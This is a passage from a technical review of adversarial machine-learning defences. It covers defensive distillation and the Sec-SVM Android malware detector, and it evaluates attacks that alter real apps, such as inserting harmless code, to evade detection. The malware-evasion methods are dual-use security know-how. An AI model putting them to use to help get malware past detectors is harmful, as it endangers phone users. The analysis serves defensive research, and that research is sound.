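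There may not have been much masking anyway. The researchers trained the teacher as usual and softened its probabilities afterwards, then trained the second network on a loss weighted 90% towards soft labels and 10% towards hard ones. If an ordinary network puts the right news category 5 logits ahead of the other three, this mixture at T = 20 trains the distilled network towards a lead of about 11 at most, far below 104. The experiment is therefore good evidence that soft labels don't protect text classifiers, but weaker evidence about the full 2015 recipe, in which the teacher also trains at the high temperature.

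They also made adversarial texts on an undistilled network and tested them on other networks. The news texts fooled a retrained undistilled network 36.9% of the time and distilled ones 32% to 34% of the time. For reviews, the rates were 25.0% for the undistilled network and 20% to 25% for the distilled ones. This attack doesn't use the distilled network's gradients, so the difference of a few points may be a small real gain in robustness.

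### Mobile networks

The wireless test is more informative because saturation cannot have made its attack fail. Gajjar and colleagues studied O-RAN, a design for mobile networks that lets operators install apps from other companies. Their targets included an app that detects jamming from radio spectrograms and one that switches cells off to save power. The attacker is a malicious app on the same platform, where it can read and alter the data other apps use. It observes the target's inputs and decisions, trains a copy of the target, and uses the copy to compute a change that it can add to any input. The attacker has to compute this change in advance to fool the jamming detector, which may have to decide within a hundredth of a second.

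Distillation raised the average change the attack needed against the jamming detector by only 0.05, while adversarial training raised it by 0.16. On the power-saving app, adversarial training also protected better overall, although distillation did better against small changes. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, at least on that app, because the defender made the training examples with the same kind of surrogate network as the attacker used.

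The extra 0.05 could mean that distillation moved the decision boundary a little further from the inputs, or that the copy matched the distilled network less closely. Either way, the gain is small compared with the possible damage. In an emulator, a successful attack on an undefended power-saving app turned off two of six capacity cells during a busy hour, and the network's download speed dropped sharply.

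### Medical images and control

Gerhart and Iyangar report that distillation cut attack success by 38%, while adversarial training cut it by 58% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 12%. It is unclear which attack these figures describe. The only attack in their methods section is Nightshade, which poisons training images and so isn't an evasion attack. They presumably ran some evasion attacks, since they say that adversarial training used examples from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and that distillation helped less against projected gradient descent. They don't say how large the changes to the images were or what distillation temperature they used.

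They also don't give the success rate before distillation or say whether the 38% cut is relative. If the attack had succeeded 80% of the time, a relative cut would leave about 50%, and a cut of 38 percentage points would leave 42%. The running time rose by 15%, which is odd because a network distilled by the 2015 recipe should be no slower than an ordinary one. They attribute the increase partly to temperature scaling, so they may have left the temperature high during use. If so, the softmax would not have saturated in the usual way. Without the missing details, nobody can tell whether a vanished gradient explains the result. They conclude that distillation is not enough against strong attacks by someone with full access to the network.

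*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, also lists distillation among the defences for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions by trial and error. Whether distillation has the same weakness here depends on the kind of network. A policy network gives each action a probability, typically through a softmax when the actions are discrete, and high-temperature training could saturate that softmax as it does a classifier's. A test on a policy network is therefore weak evidence unless it includes an attack on the logits. A value network estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. It has no softmax to saturate, so an attacker can follow the slopes of the estimates directly.

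### Does it help against unskilled attackers?

A defender could reply that most attackers aren't researchers. If they download an attack and run it with the default settings, a defence that stops it is worth having, even if an expert could get round it. Distillation also adds no computation once the network is running. This is a reasonable argument, and the fall from 64% to 38.5% on Android malware is the best result in its favour.

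Distillation mainly hinders attacks that need the network's weights, which unskilled attackers seldom have. Stokes and colleagues thought that stealing a model from a company's servers would probably take a successful phishing campaign, though extracting one from antivirus software on a user's computer would be much easier. An attacker who can do either can probably also get around distillation by dividing the logits by T. An attacker without the weights has to copy the model or use adversarial examples made for another one, and distillation does little to stop either approach.

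The available attacks have improved as well. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on distilled networks without adjustment, and free software libraries have included it for years. Soll and colleagues also put the code for their text attack online. A defence that stops only the default attacks of 2015 offers little protection against someone who downloads a current one.

The least skilled attackers don't alter their malware at all. Suppose distillation makes a detector miss five more of every 100 unaltered malicious apps. At the attack success rates Grosse and colleagues measured, it would catch about 20 more of every 100 apps altered to evade it. The distilled detector would then catch more malware overall only if more than about one malware author in five used the attack they tested.

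To justify using distillation, a defender would need records of what people actually try against deployed systems, and a trial in which non-specialists ran current tools against distilled and ordinary networks, that counted both missed malware and false alarms. Distillation would also have to beat other simple defences, but in the Windows tests a majority vote among three or five networks stopped more of the same attacks. None of these studies provides the evidence needed. Gajjar and colleagues come closest, since they built their attack from established methods, but they had in mind an attacker linked to a nation state.

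## How does a secure SVM work, and how much did it gain in its first tests?

The secure SVM, Sec-SVM, moves the decision boundary, whereas defensive distillation mostly hid the gradient and barely moved the boundary. It is a linear malware detector with a limit on every feature's weight, so an attacker has to change more features to get a malicious app past it. When Demontis and colleagues first tested it in 2017, changing two features per app reduced a standard SVM's detection rate to 60%. Reducing Sec-SVM's rate to 60% took fifteen changes.

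### What Drebin looks at

Sec-SVM is a version of Drebin, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed to detect Android malware on the phone itself. Monitoring every app as it runs would take too much computing power, so Drebin reads an app's files without running the app. This took ten seconds on average on five popular phones. Drebin collects eight kinds of text string from the app's manifest and compiled code.

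| Source | Kind of string | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware the app requests | GPS |
| Manifest | Permissions the app requests | Sending text messages |
| Manifest | Names of the app's components | A service name that several variants of one malware family share |
| Manifest | System events the app listens for | The phone has finished starting up |
| Code | Calls that require a permission | Sending a text message |
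| Code | Permissions the code actually uses | Sending text messages |
| Code | Suspicious calls | Reading the phone's identifier |
| Code | Network addresses | A web address in the code |

Every distinct string is a feature. Arp and colleagues found about 545,000 of them in the Drebin dataset, so an app's vector has that many entries, nearly all of them zero. Only the strings that an app contains affect its score, so a phone can compute the score quickly by looking up and adding their weights. To explain the score to the user, Drebin picks the strings that raised it most and turns them into sentences, for example that the app requests permission to send text messages.

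In these first tests, Drebin detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, or one false alarm for every 100 harmless apps. It did better than nine of the ten antivirus scanners in the comparison.

### Why a few large weights are a weakness

Suppose a malicious app scores 3, and two strings that it lacks have weights of −2.5 and −1. Adding the first lowers the score to 0.5, and adding the second lowers it to −0.5, so the detector classifies the app as benign. If no weight could be lower than −0.5, the attacker would need seven additions, because six would only lower the score to zero, which Drebin still treats as malware.

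Standard training produces large weights because the apps in the training data don't change in response to the detector. If nobody is trying to fool the detector, a string that is common in harmless apps and rare in malware is good evidence that an app is harmless, so it gets a large negative weight. The strings that Demontis and colleagues' attack most often added to get past the standard SVM included the declaration that an app uses a touchscreen and a request for permission to use account credentials. Each appeared in less than 1% of the malicious apps, and an attacker can add both to the manifest without changing the malicious code.

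### Earlier attempts to spread the weights

Spam filters have the same weakness. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, adds up the weights of several hundred yes-or-no tests. Its developers adjusted the learned weights by hand because they didn't consider them reliable enough against spammers.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed ways to make the weights more even automatically. One was to train many linear filters on the same messages, each with a different random selection of features, and average their weights. For example, a filter trained with both "viagra" and "pharmacy" might give them weights of 2 and 0.2, because the first word already identifies most of the spam. A filter trained without "viagra" has to rely more on "pharmacy" and might give it a weight of 1.4. Averaging the two filters gives weights of 1.0 and 0.8. The average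 of several linear filters is itself a linear filter, so it takes no longer to run than a single filter.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, compared this method with bagging, which gives each filter a random resample of the training messages instead of a random selection of features. They trained filters on 20,000 emails, with 20,000 words as features, and scored the evenness of the weights from 0 (one word has all the weight) to 1 (all words have equal weight). The best results were a rise from 0.233 to 0.274 for an SVM and from 0.309 to 0.346 for logistic regression, another linear classifier.

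Bagging made both the SVM and logistic regression filters harder to evade and slightly improved their accuracy on unaltered mail. Random feature selection helped logistic regression a little, but it never made the SVM harder to evade, even when it spread the SVM's weights more evenly across all the features. Averaging evened out the weights only modestly, and neither method limited the largest weight.

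### A limit on every weight

Demontis and colleagues began with how much damage each change can do. Suppose an attacker changes K yes-or-no features, turning an app's vector x into x′. The average fall in the score per change is

(f(x) − f(x′)) / K = w·(x − x′) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ max |wⱼ|

where |w₍₁₎| is the largest absolute weight, |w₍₂₎| the second largest, and so on. The first inequality holds because the attacker can do no better than change the K features with the largest absolute weights. The second holds because an average can't be greater than its largest term. The last quantity, the largest absolute weight, is the L∞ norm of w.

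To evade the detector, the attacker has to reduce the score by more than f(x), which takes more than f(x) / max |wⱼ| changes. In the example above, 3 / 2.5 is 1.2, so evasion takes at least two changes. With a limit of 0.5 on the weights, 3 / 0.5 is 6, so it takes at least seven. Computing this guaranteed lower bound on the minimum distance requires only a division, while a similar bound for a neural network needs a layer-by-layer proof.

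Sec-SVM solves the same training problem as the standard SVM, with one added condition:

lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k

The lower limit lₖ is negative and the upper limit uₖ is positive. Demontis and colleagues chose limits over a penalty on the largest weight because a defender can set them separately for each feature, depending on how easily an attacker can change that feature.

#### Why shrinking all the weights would not help

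The guarantee depends only on the ratio of the score to the largest weight, so shrinking all the weights and the constant b by the same factor doesn't strengthen it. If the defender multiplies them all by 0.2, the largest weight in the example falls from 2.5 to 0.5, but the app's score also falls, from 3 to 0.6. The two additions now lower the score by 0.5 and 0.2, to −0.1, so the app still gets through.

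The limits on the weights are useful because the hinge loss fixes the scale of the scores. The loss is zero only if malicious apps score at least 1 and benign apps score −1 or less, a difference of at least 2. If each feature can contribute at most 0.5 to that difference, a malicious app and a benign app must differ in at least four features, or at least 20 if the maximum is 0.1. Shrinking all the weights would leave a large loss, so to reduce it within the limits, training has to find additional features that separate malware from benign apps.

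The limits will reduce accuracy when too few features separate malicious apps from harmless ones. For example, if a malicious app differs from a harmless one in only three features, no detector with a limit of 0.5 can give both apps a loss of zero. The method suits Drebin because Android apps contain many overlapping clues.

### How training keeps the weights within the limits

The training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent with one extra step:

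1. Pick a random subset of the training apps and compute the gradient of the objective on it.
2. Move the weights and the constant b a small step in the direction that reduces the objective.
3. Set any weight that has crossed its limit back to the limit. With an upper limit of 0.5, a weight of 0.57 becomes 0.5.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller steps until the objective hardly changes.

Capping the weights after training would be simpler but worse, because the other weights couldn't adjust to compensate. If step 3 of training holds one weight at 0.5, the apps that relied on a larger weight still have a hinge loss, so the following steps raise the weights of other features that identify those apps. The limits also keep the problem convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

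Someone still has to choose the limits. Demontis and colleagues tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1, the same for all features. For each combination they trained detectors on part of the training data and simulated attacks on the rest. They chose the combination with the highest value of

A + λS, with λ = 0.01

A is the detection rate without an attack, at a false positive rate of 1%. S is the average detection rate as a simulated attacker with perfect knowledge changes one feature, then two, and so on up to a maximum.

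Because λ is so small and S can't exceed 1, greater security can make up for a loss of at most one percentage point in ordinary detection. In effect, the rule chooses the most secure limits among those that detect unaltered malware almost equally well. The large gain in the tests therefore suggests that Drebin had been relying on a few features unnecessarily.

### Which attacks do the limits suit?

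The sensitivity bound assumes that the attacker's trouble depends on the number of changed features. A result from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up in the worst case, shows how the best penalty depends on that assumption. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an opponent who disturbs the training examples to make the classifier's total hinge loss as large as possible. The opponent has a budget c for all the examples together. Xu and colleagues proved that minimising this worst-case loss is the same as minimising

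c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

on the undisturbed examples. The norm in the penalty is the dual of the norm that measures the opponent's changes.

An example with a positive hinge loss loses one more unit for every unit by which the opponent moves its score in the wrong direction. If the L1 norm measures the changes, the opponent does best by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. This raises the total loss by c times the largest weight, so the matching penalty is the L∞ norm. The same reasoning gives the other pairs:

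| Norm that limits the opponent | The opponent's best move | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Change only the feature with the largest weight | L∞, the largest absolute weight |
| L2 | Change every feature in proportion to its weight | L2, as in the standard SVM |
| L∞ | Change every feature by the same amount | L1, the sum of absolute weights |

The result holds only if no linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, which ensures that the opponent always has an example with a positive loss to alter. Without this condition, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

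A standard SVM is suited to resisting small changes spread over all the features, but a malware author makes a few large ones. Sec-SVM keeps the standard L2 penalty and also limits each feature's weight, which acts as an additional L∞ penalty.

The theorem explains why the largest weight is the right quantity to control, but the guarantee for each app comes from the sensitivity bound, not the theorem. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker whose total changes are limited across the whole training set and who can change a feature by a fraction, whereas a malware author can make the maximum change to every app and must add or remove whole strings.

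### Security or sparsity

Spreading the weights conflicts with another design aim for small, fast classifiers, which is to give most features a weight of exactly zero. Suppose four features always occur together and the detector needs a total contribution of 2 from them. It could put all the weight on one feature or divide it equally among the four.

| Weights | L1 norm | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
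| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

An L1 penalty is the same for both detectors, so training will favour a single feature if that feature is even slightly more informative. The L∞ penalty favours equal weights most strongly. The first detector needs only one of the four features, but an attacker who can remove that feature wipes out the whole contribution. The attacker would have to remove all four to do the same to the second detector, which weights them equally.

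Demontis, Russu and colleagues tested this trade-off on spam and malicious PDF files in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017, first presented in 2016). They trained linear SVMs on small samples with five penalties, using 200 words as features for the spam and 114 keyword counts for the PDFs. The SVM with the L∞ penalty kept its performance best as the attacker changed more features. A mixture of the L1 and L∞ penalties produced many more zero weights and still gave reasonable security.

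They also attacked images of the digit 9 to make the classifiers misclassify them as 8. Classifiers whose penalty included the L∞ norm did better when the attack changed a few pixels a lot, while the standard SVM did better when the attack changed many pixels slightly. The theory of Xu and colleagues predicts this result, so Sec-SVM's limits on its weights protect against only one kind of evasion attack.

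The PDF test also showed a problem with measuring security by the evenness of the weights. The mixed penalty gave less even weights than the standard SVM but better protection. The attacker could only add keywords, so large positive weights did no harm, but they reduce measured evenness just as much as large negative ones.

For Drebin, the loss of sparsity adds little computing time, because the phone adds up the weights of only the strings that the app contains. It does more harm to Drebin's explanations, which list an app's most suspicious features. If dozens of those features have a weight equal to the upper limit, the choice of which ones to list is largely arbitrary.

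### Other SVMs designed for an opponent

Globerson and Roweis (2006) had already criticised even weighting as too generic. They used quadratic programming to train classifiers to do as well as possible against an opponent who deletes the features whose loss does the most damage in each example. This suits spam, where a spammer can disguise a telltale word by misspelling it. It suits Android malware less well, because removing a feature from an app can break it, while adding one is usually safe.

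In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (2012), Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues trained SVMs against two simulated opponents. One could alter the data almost at will, and the other was more restrained. Training against the stronger opponent made the SVM too pessimistic when the real attacks were weaker.

A linear SVM treats everything on one side of its boundary as benign, however little it resembles a real app. Nonlinear SVMs use a kernel function to draw curved boundaries. In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) looked for curved boundaries that enclose the legitimate examples more closely, so that a malicious file has to resemble a legitimate one to get through. In their tests on spam and PDF malware, the choice of kernel was crucial, and penalising the two kinds of classification error differently could improve security further.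 But a kernel SVM has no fixed weight for each feature, so a defender can't simply cap the weights as in Sec-SVM or use them to work out the best attack.

### The first tests of Sec-SVM

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, nearly the same collection as in the original Drebin study. They counted an app as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, they drew 30,000 apps at random for training and another 30,000 for the attacker to learn from. The remaining 67,000 or so, including about 3,000 malicious ones, formed the test set. Drebin extracted more than a million distinct strings from the apps. The researchers kept only the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between malicious and benign apps, and dropping the rest hardly affected accuracy.

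They compared Sec-SVM with the standard SVM and with an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. They also trained a fourth detector, a Sec-SVM that used only manifest strings, because an attacker can't easily remove them.

Without an attack, the averaged SVM did best, detecting more than 96% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The standard SVM came next, with Sec-SVM slightly behind it. The manifest-only version, which ignored the code to make its features hard to remove, detected significantly less malware.

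#### Attackers with different knowledge

The tests covered four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Nothing about the detector | Run a commercial tool that disguises code |
| Mimicry | The features, and a separate set of apps | Make the app's features resemble those of harmless apps |
| Limited knowledge | Also the training algorithm | Train a surrogate SVM and attack its weights |
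| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the trained weights | Attack the detector's own weights |

The last three attackers changed the feature vectors. In one version of each attack they could only add features, and in the other they could also remove features that came from the code, but not those that came from the manifest.

The standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker with perfect knowledge made two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to 60% after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio is 7.5. It applies to only one point on the security evaluation curve and could be larger or smaller at other detection rates.

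#### Where the gain came from

The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the standard SVM, 1 in the averaged SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Rescaling can't explain the difference between the standard SVM and Sec-SVM, because Sec-SVM's weights were also more even relative to their total. The feature most often changed by the attack accounted for 0.25% of the total absolute weight in the standard SVM. In Sec-SVM, the figure was 0.04%.

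The smaller maximum weight alone would not produce a 7.5-fold gain. If an app had the same score under both detectors, and the attacker could always find features with weights at Sec-SVM's limit, the gain would be at most fivefold. Higher scores under Sec-SVM might explain the rest, or the choice of limits might. Demontis and colleagues report that the parameter search gave Sec-SVM larger limits for signs of malware than for signs of harmlessness. If the upper limit was 0.5 in every run, the only smaller option for the lower limit was −0.1. Adding a harmless feature could then reduce the score by at most 0.1, compared with up to 0.5 for removing a suspicious one.

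The attacker's choices support this explanation. Against the standard SVM, the features the attack changed most often were ones it added, whereas against Sec-SVM it mostly removed features. Its most frequent target was a call that reads the phone's network operator code. The call appeared in 46% of the malicious apps, and the attack removed it in about 40% of cases. Removing a call from working code is harder than adding a line to the manifest, so Sec-SVM may have made evasion more difficult than the number of changes shows.

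#### Attackers with less knowledge

Sec-SVM was also much harder to evade than the other detectors when the attacker had to use a surrogate. The mimicry attacker doesn't train a classifier and instead estimates each weight from how often the feature occurs. A string found in 10% of malware and 40% of harmless apps gets an estimated weight of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the attacker adds it before one with an estimate of −0.1. This attack was less effective than the surrogate attack for the same number of changes. After many changes, however, the vectors of the altered malware were almost identical to those of harmless apps, and no classifier that uses these features could have told them apart.

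For the obfuscation test, Demontis and colleagues took about 1,500 malicious apps from other collections and disguised each in seven ways with DexGuard, a tool that developers use to protect legitimate apps from copying. Every detector still caught at least 90% at a false positive rate of 1%. Sec-SVM did about as well as the averaged SVM, and the standard SVM typically did worse. Even the most effective of the seven methods, which encrypted most of the app's code, left the manifest intact. The attack is fixed and doesn't target Drebin, so these detection rates are weak evidence of security. Some of the 1,500 apps were also in the Drebin collection, which may have made them easier to detect.

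### Why gradient masking cannot explain the gain

The attacker with perfect knowledge uses a short procedure, which Biggio, Fumera and Roli had also used on spam filters in 2010:

1. Sort the features by absolute weight, largest first.
2. Go down the list. If the app has a feature with a positive weight, and removal is allowed, remove it. If the app lacks a feature with a negative weight, add it. Otherwise skip the feature.
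3. Stop at the maximum number of changes.

A greedy search like this finds the best attack on a linear detector, because each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. Removing a feature with a weight of 0.4 lowers the score by 0.4, whatever else the attacker has changed. The best set of fifteen permitted changes is therefore the fifteen that lower the score most individually. On a neural network, the same search can miss a better attack, because each change alters the effect of the next.

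For this kind of attacker, the procedure finds the exact minimum distance, whereas the attacks on distilled networks found only an upper bound. Vanishing gradients can't make it fail, because multiplying all the weights by a millionth wouldn't change the order of the weights. The test was also adaptive from the start, because the attacker used Sec-SVM's own weights. The measured increase in the number of feature changes is therefore real.

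That certainty depends on treating the features as independent, but in a real app they are connected. If an app already requests permission to send text messages, adding one call that sends a message can switch on the features for a restricted call, a suspicious call and a used permission all at once. That single addition would count as up to three changes in the attack on the vectors, and some of them might raise the score instead of lowering it. Tests on working apps have to deal with these side effects.

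### A second set of tests

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), including several of Sec-SVM's designers, tested it again in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* They used the Drebin apps, which date from 2010 to 2012, and a newer collection of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. The attacker had perfect knowledge but could only add features. On both collections, fooling Sec-SVM took more than 20 added features on average, so the gain was not limited to the older malware. Its detection rate on unaltered malware was again slightly lower than that of the other detectors. These attacks also altered feature vectors rather than the apps themselves, so they provide no further evidence about real apps.

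Melis and colleagues mainly asked whether a defender could estimate robustness without running attacks. They computed how much each feature of an app contributed to its score and measured how evenly the contributions were spread. For one malicious app that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, the ten largest contributions under a nonlinear SVM ranged from 3.5% to 10.4% of the total. Under Sec-SVM, all ten were between 3.4% and 3.5%, and evading Sec-SVM took 31 additions.

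Across many apps, more even contributions generally correlated with greater robustness. Using one of the two measures of evenness, the correlation for Sec-SVM was 0.77 on the Drebin apps and 0.61 on the newer ones. For ridge regression, another linear classifier, it was 0.47 and 0.18. Melis and colleagues suggest that designers could use such measures to choose the most resilient detector without running computationally demanding attack simulations.

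However, measuring evenness is a doubtful substitute for attacking a linear detector. When an attacker can only add features, the app's existing features affect the result almost entirely through their total score. An app with a score of 3 needs the same additions whether the score comes from one feature or thirty, unless it already contains some of the features the attacker would add. The correlation may arise simply because apps with many suspicious features tend to have both higher scores and more even contributions. The exact attack on a linear detector is also quick to compute, so there is little reason to estimate its result. Evenness could be more useful for nonlinear detectors, where attacks take much longer.

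### What the designers conceded

Like Drebin, Sec-SVM can't analyse code that an app downloads or decrypts as it runs, and Demontis and colleagues left attacks that use such code out of their study. They argued that these methods leave traces in an app that would justify running it under observation instead. They acknowledged that an attacker who can make enough changes will always succeed, but thought that making many changes without breaking the app or leaving traces might be very difficult.

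Sec-SVM's developers said its performance against attackers with perfect or limited knowledge might be unsatisfying, even though it was much better than the standard SVM's. They suggested retraining the detector often and varying how the training data are collected, so that attackers can't learn enough about it. This may slow attackers down, but it relies on secrecy, which Kerckhoffs' principle warns against.

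The most important concession about the fifteen-change result is that the first tests used the same pair of limits for all 10,000 features, although Sec-SVM can have stricter limits for features that are easy to change. Demontis and colleagues defended this by saying that it may be very difficult to identify which features are harder to manipulate. But their own account of how attackers alter apps shows large differences in difficulty. An attacker can add a network address by inserting a method that contains the address and never runs, and 3,777 of the 10,000 features were network addresses. Removing a suspicious call is harder because the attacker has to encrypt the method or class that makes it. This can introduce new suspicious calls, and one mistake can stop the app from working.

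## Does the secure SVM's gain survive when attackers alter real apps?

Attackers can get real, working apps past Sec-SVM, and altering an app usually takes a computer a few minutes. In 2017 tests, Sec-SVM raised the number of features an attacker had to change from two to fifteen. Part of that gain survives, since an attacker who edits an app in very small steps still needs about six times as many steps against Sec-SVM as against a standard SVM. But one larger addition can change dozens of features at once, and Sec-SVM is much less of an obstacle to attackers who make such additions.

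### From a feature vector back to an app

The 2017 attacks flipped ones and zeros in a vector, but a malware author has to change the app itself so that Drebin computes the desired vector from it. Researchers call the set of real apps the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. Drebin's conversion from app to vector can't be reversed in general, because many apps share the same vector and some vectors match no working app.

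Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out how the two spaces are related. An attacker who wants to switch on one feature, such as a particular call, may also have to add the call's parameters and the classes it depends on, which switches on further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. The attacker didn't choose them for their weights, so they can raise or lower the app's score.

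Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real app can evade a detector only if some permitted change to its feature vector would also evade it. Sec-SVM's guarantee therefore still holds for real apps, and the app in the earlier example, which scores 3 under a weight limit of 0.5, still needs at least seven changed features to evade detection. Conversely, Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if an attacker can set any feature to any value without changing the others, every attack on the vectors has a counterpart among real apps.

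#### Thirteen changes in one addition

The guarantee is stated in numbers of features, but an attacker may be able to change several at once. Suppose the attacker copies one component from a harmless app into that app. The component switches on ten features with a weight of −0.5 and, as side effects, three with a weight of +0.5. The score changes by 10 × (−0.5) + 3 × 0.5 = −3.5, from 3 to −0.5, and Sec-SVM classifies the app as benign. Against the standard SVM, the attacker got the same change by adding two separate strings, with weights of −2.5 and −1.

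| Detector | Changed features | Additions to the app |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 2 | 2 |
| Sec-SVM | 13 | 1 |

Sec-SVM looks more than six times as hard to evade when the measure is the number of features, but it was easier to evade when the measure is the number of additions. The side effects make the defence look stronger because even the three features that hindered the attacker count towards the total.

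The guarantee weakens when one addition can change several features. If it can change up to m features, it can lower the score f(x) by up to m times the weight limit, so evasion takes more than f(x) / (m × limit) additions. With a score of 3, m = 13 and a limit of 0.5, that is 3 / 6.5, or less than one, so the guarantee is only that the attacker must make at least one addition.

Real components can be large. He, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Query-Based Attack against ML-Based Android Malware Detection under Zero Knowledge Setting*, took components from 100 harmless apps. A service, a component that runs in the background, brought in about 175 classes and 873 functions on average. Drebin doesn't turn every function into a feature, but that much code is likely to contain many of the calls and network addresses that Drebin does record.

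### What a real attack has to respect

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone designing an attack on real objects should specify:

- **Available changes.** The attacker may be able to add code but not remove it, for example.
- **Preserved behaviour.** The altered app must still do what the malware author wants. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so researchers run tests.
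- **Plausibility.** The app should look like an ordinary app to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change should survive simple clean-up before classification, such as deleting code that never runs.

They use these standards to criticise the attack in which Grosse and colleagues added lines to the manifest, because a defender could detect and discard the unused permissions.

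In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) accept the first two requirements but don't treat the last two as strict. They argue that malware only has to fool the detector, not a human analyst, and that no machine-learning detector for Android performs the clean-up that others call trivial. That is reasonable for judging how robust Sec-SVM is as published. But a company deciding what to deploy could add the clean-up, which might stop some attacks regardless of the SVM's weights.

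### Adding harmless code to malware

Pierazzi and colleagues gave their attacker perfect knowledge of the detector but allowed it only to add to an app. The attack first collects pieces of code from harmless apps, looking for the 500 features that most lower the detector's score. It estimates each piece's side effects by inserting it into a nearly empty app, and discards any piece that would raise the score overall. It then ranks the rest by how much each would lower a given malicious app's score, and selects them in order until the predicted score is low enough. The added code sits behind a condition that is never true, so it shouldn't run. To keep the app inconspicuous, each piece may add at most one permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

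The test used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. The Sec-SVM limited every weight to 0.25, though an appendix gives 0.2. One version of the attack only required the app to cross the decision boundary, while the other required it to go far enough past the boundary to get a score typical of harmless apps.

Every app that the attack rebuilt evaded its target, whether the standard SVM or Sec-SVM, in every version of the attack. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features and made measures such as app size somewhat higher. But most of the altered apps stayed within the normal range for harmless apps, and those made to evade Sec-SVM differed little from those made to evade the standard SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as the original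 evaluation did, overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

#### The apps that the 100% leaves out

The success rate excludes apps on which the code-insertion software failed. These were a sizeable minority, and larger for Sec-SVM:

| Target | Attack only crosses the boundary | Attack goes well beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 10.5% excluded | 15.0% excluded |
| Sec-SVM | 19.6% excluded | 26.7% excluded |

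Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype and say the failures do not reflect a theoretical limit on the attack. That seems right, since an attacker could repair the software or try different pieces of code. Still, the failure rate rose with the amount of code the attack had to insert, so Sec-SVM made the attack less reliable in practice.

The success rate also covers only malware that the detector caught before the attack. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the standard SVM detected 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). Sec-SVM therefore missed 1,222 more unaltered malicious apps than the standard SVM.

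These figures allow a rough comparison, which favours the defence because it counts every software failure as a detection. If all malware authors used the first version of the attack, Sec-SVM would catch about 14% of the malware and the standard SVM about 9%. If none of them did, Sec-SVM would catch 69% and the standard SVM 90%. Sec-SVM would catch more malware overall only if more than about five in six authors used the attack and none of those whose apps failed to build tried again.

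But a loss of 21 percentage points is probably not typical of Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues found only a slight loss at a fixed false positive rate. Pierazzi and colleagues instead fixed the threshold at a score of zero, so the two detectors may also have had different false positive rates. They chose the weight limit by allowing a small loss in a summary of performance across all thresholds, which can hide a larger loss at any one threshold. They also attributed part of the loss to minor problems in training their version of Sec-SVM.

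#### A random split

Pierazzi and colleagues split the apps at random into training and test sets, so the detectors were trained on apps as recent as those they were tested on. In real use, a detector faces newer apps than it was trained on, and its performance falls. The researchers chose a random split because, with a split by date, they couldn't have told whether an app evaded detection because of the attack or because malware had changed in the meantime. They also reasoned that a random split should make evasion harder, since detectors tend to be more confident about apps that resemble their training data. The choice therefore doesn't exaggerate the attack's success, though it probably inflates both detectors' detection rates on unaltered apps.

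### Did the altered apps still work?

Pierazzi and colleagues checked the altered apps by installing and starting them on an emulator. This shows that an app isn't badly damaged, but the check can miss malicious behaviour, which often runs in the background.

Scano and colleagues tried to repeat the attack with the original code and 100 malicious apps per detector. It produced only 4 altered apps against the standard SVM and none against Sec-SVM. After one repair it produced an evasive app every time, but none of the 50 they tested ran properly. After a second repair all 50 ran, and 32 of them still made the system calls that the researchers had recorded in the original malware. (The paper's text gives 38.)

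This weakens the 2019 evidence but doesn't overturn it. Scano and colleagues found that the software's stability depended heavily on the versions of several Android development tools, so the apps made in 2019 may have worked better than theirs. But nobody had shown that the 2019 apps kept their malicious behaviour, and the claim that evading Sec-SVM was practical depended on their doing so.

DroidBreaker, Scano and colleagues' own attack, provides better evidence. It makes small edits instead of copying in whole pieces of other apps. It can add a permission, a call, a network address or a component declaration, and can disguise some of what the malware already contains. It runs each altered app on a real phone and compares its recorded system calls with those of the original. Of 50 apps tested this way, 46 passed. Two of the others broke even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them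 without changes, and for the remaining two the recording software couldn't capture all the calls.

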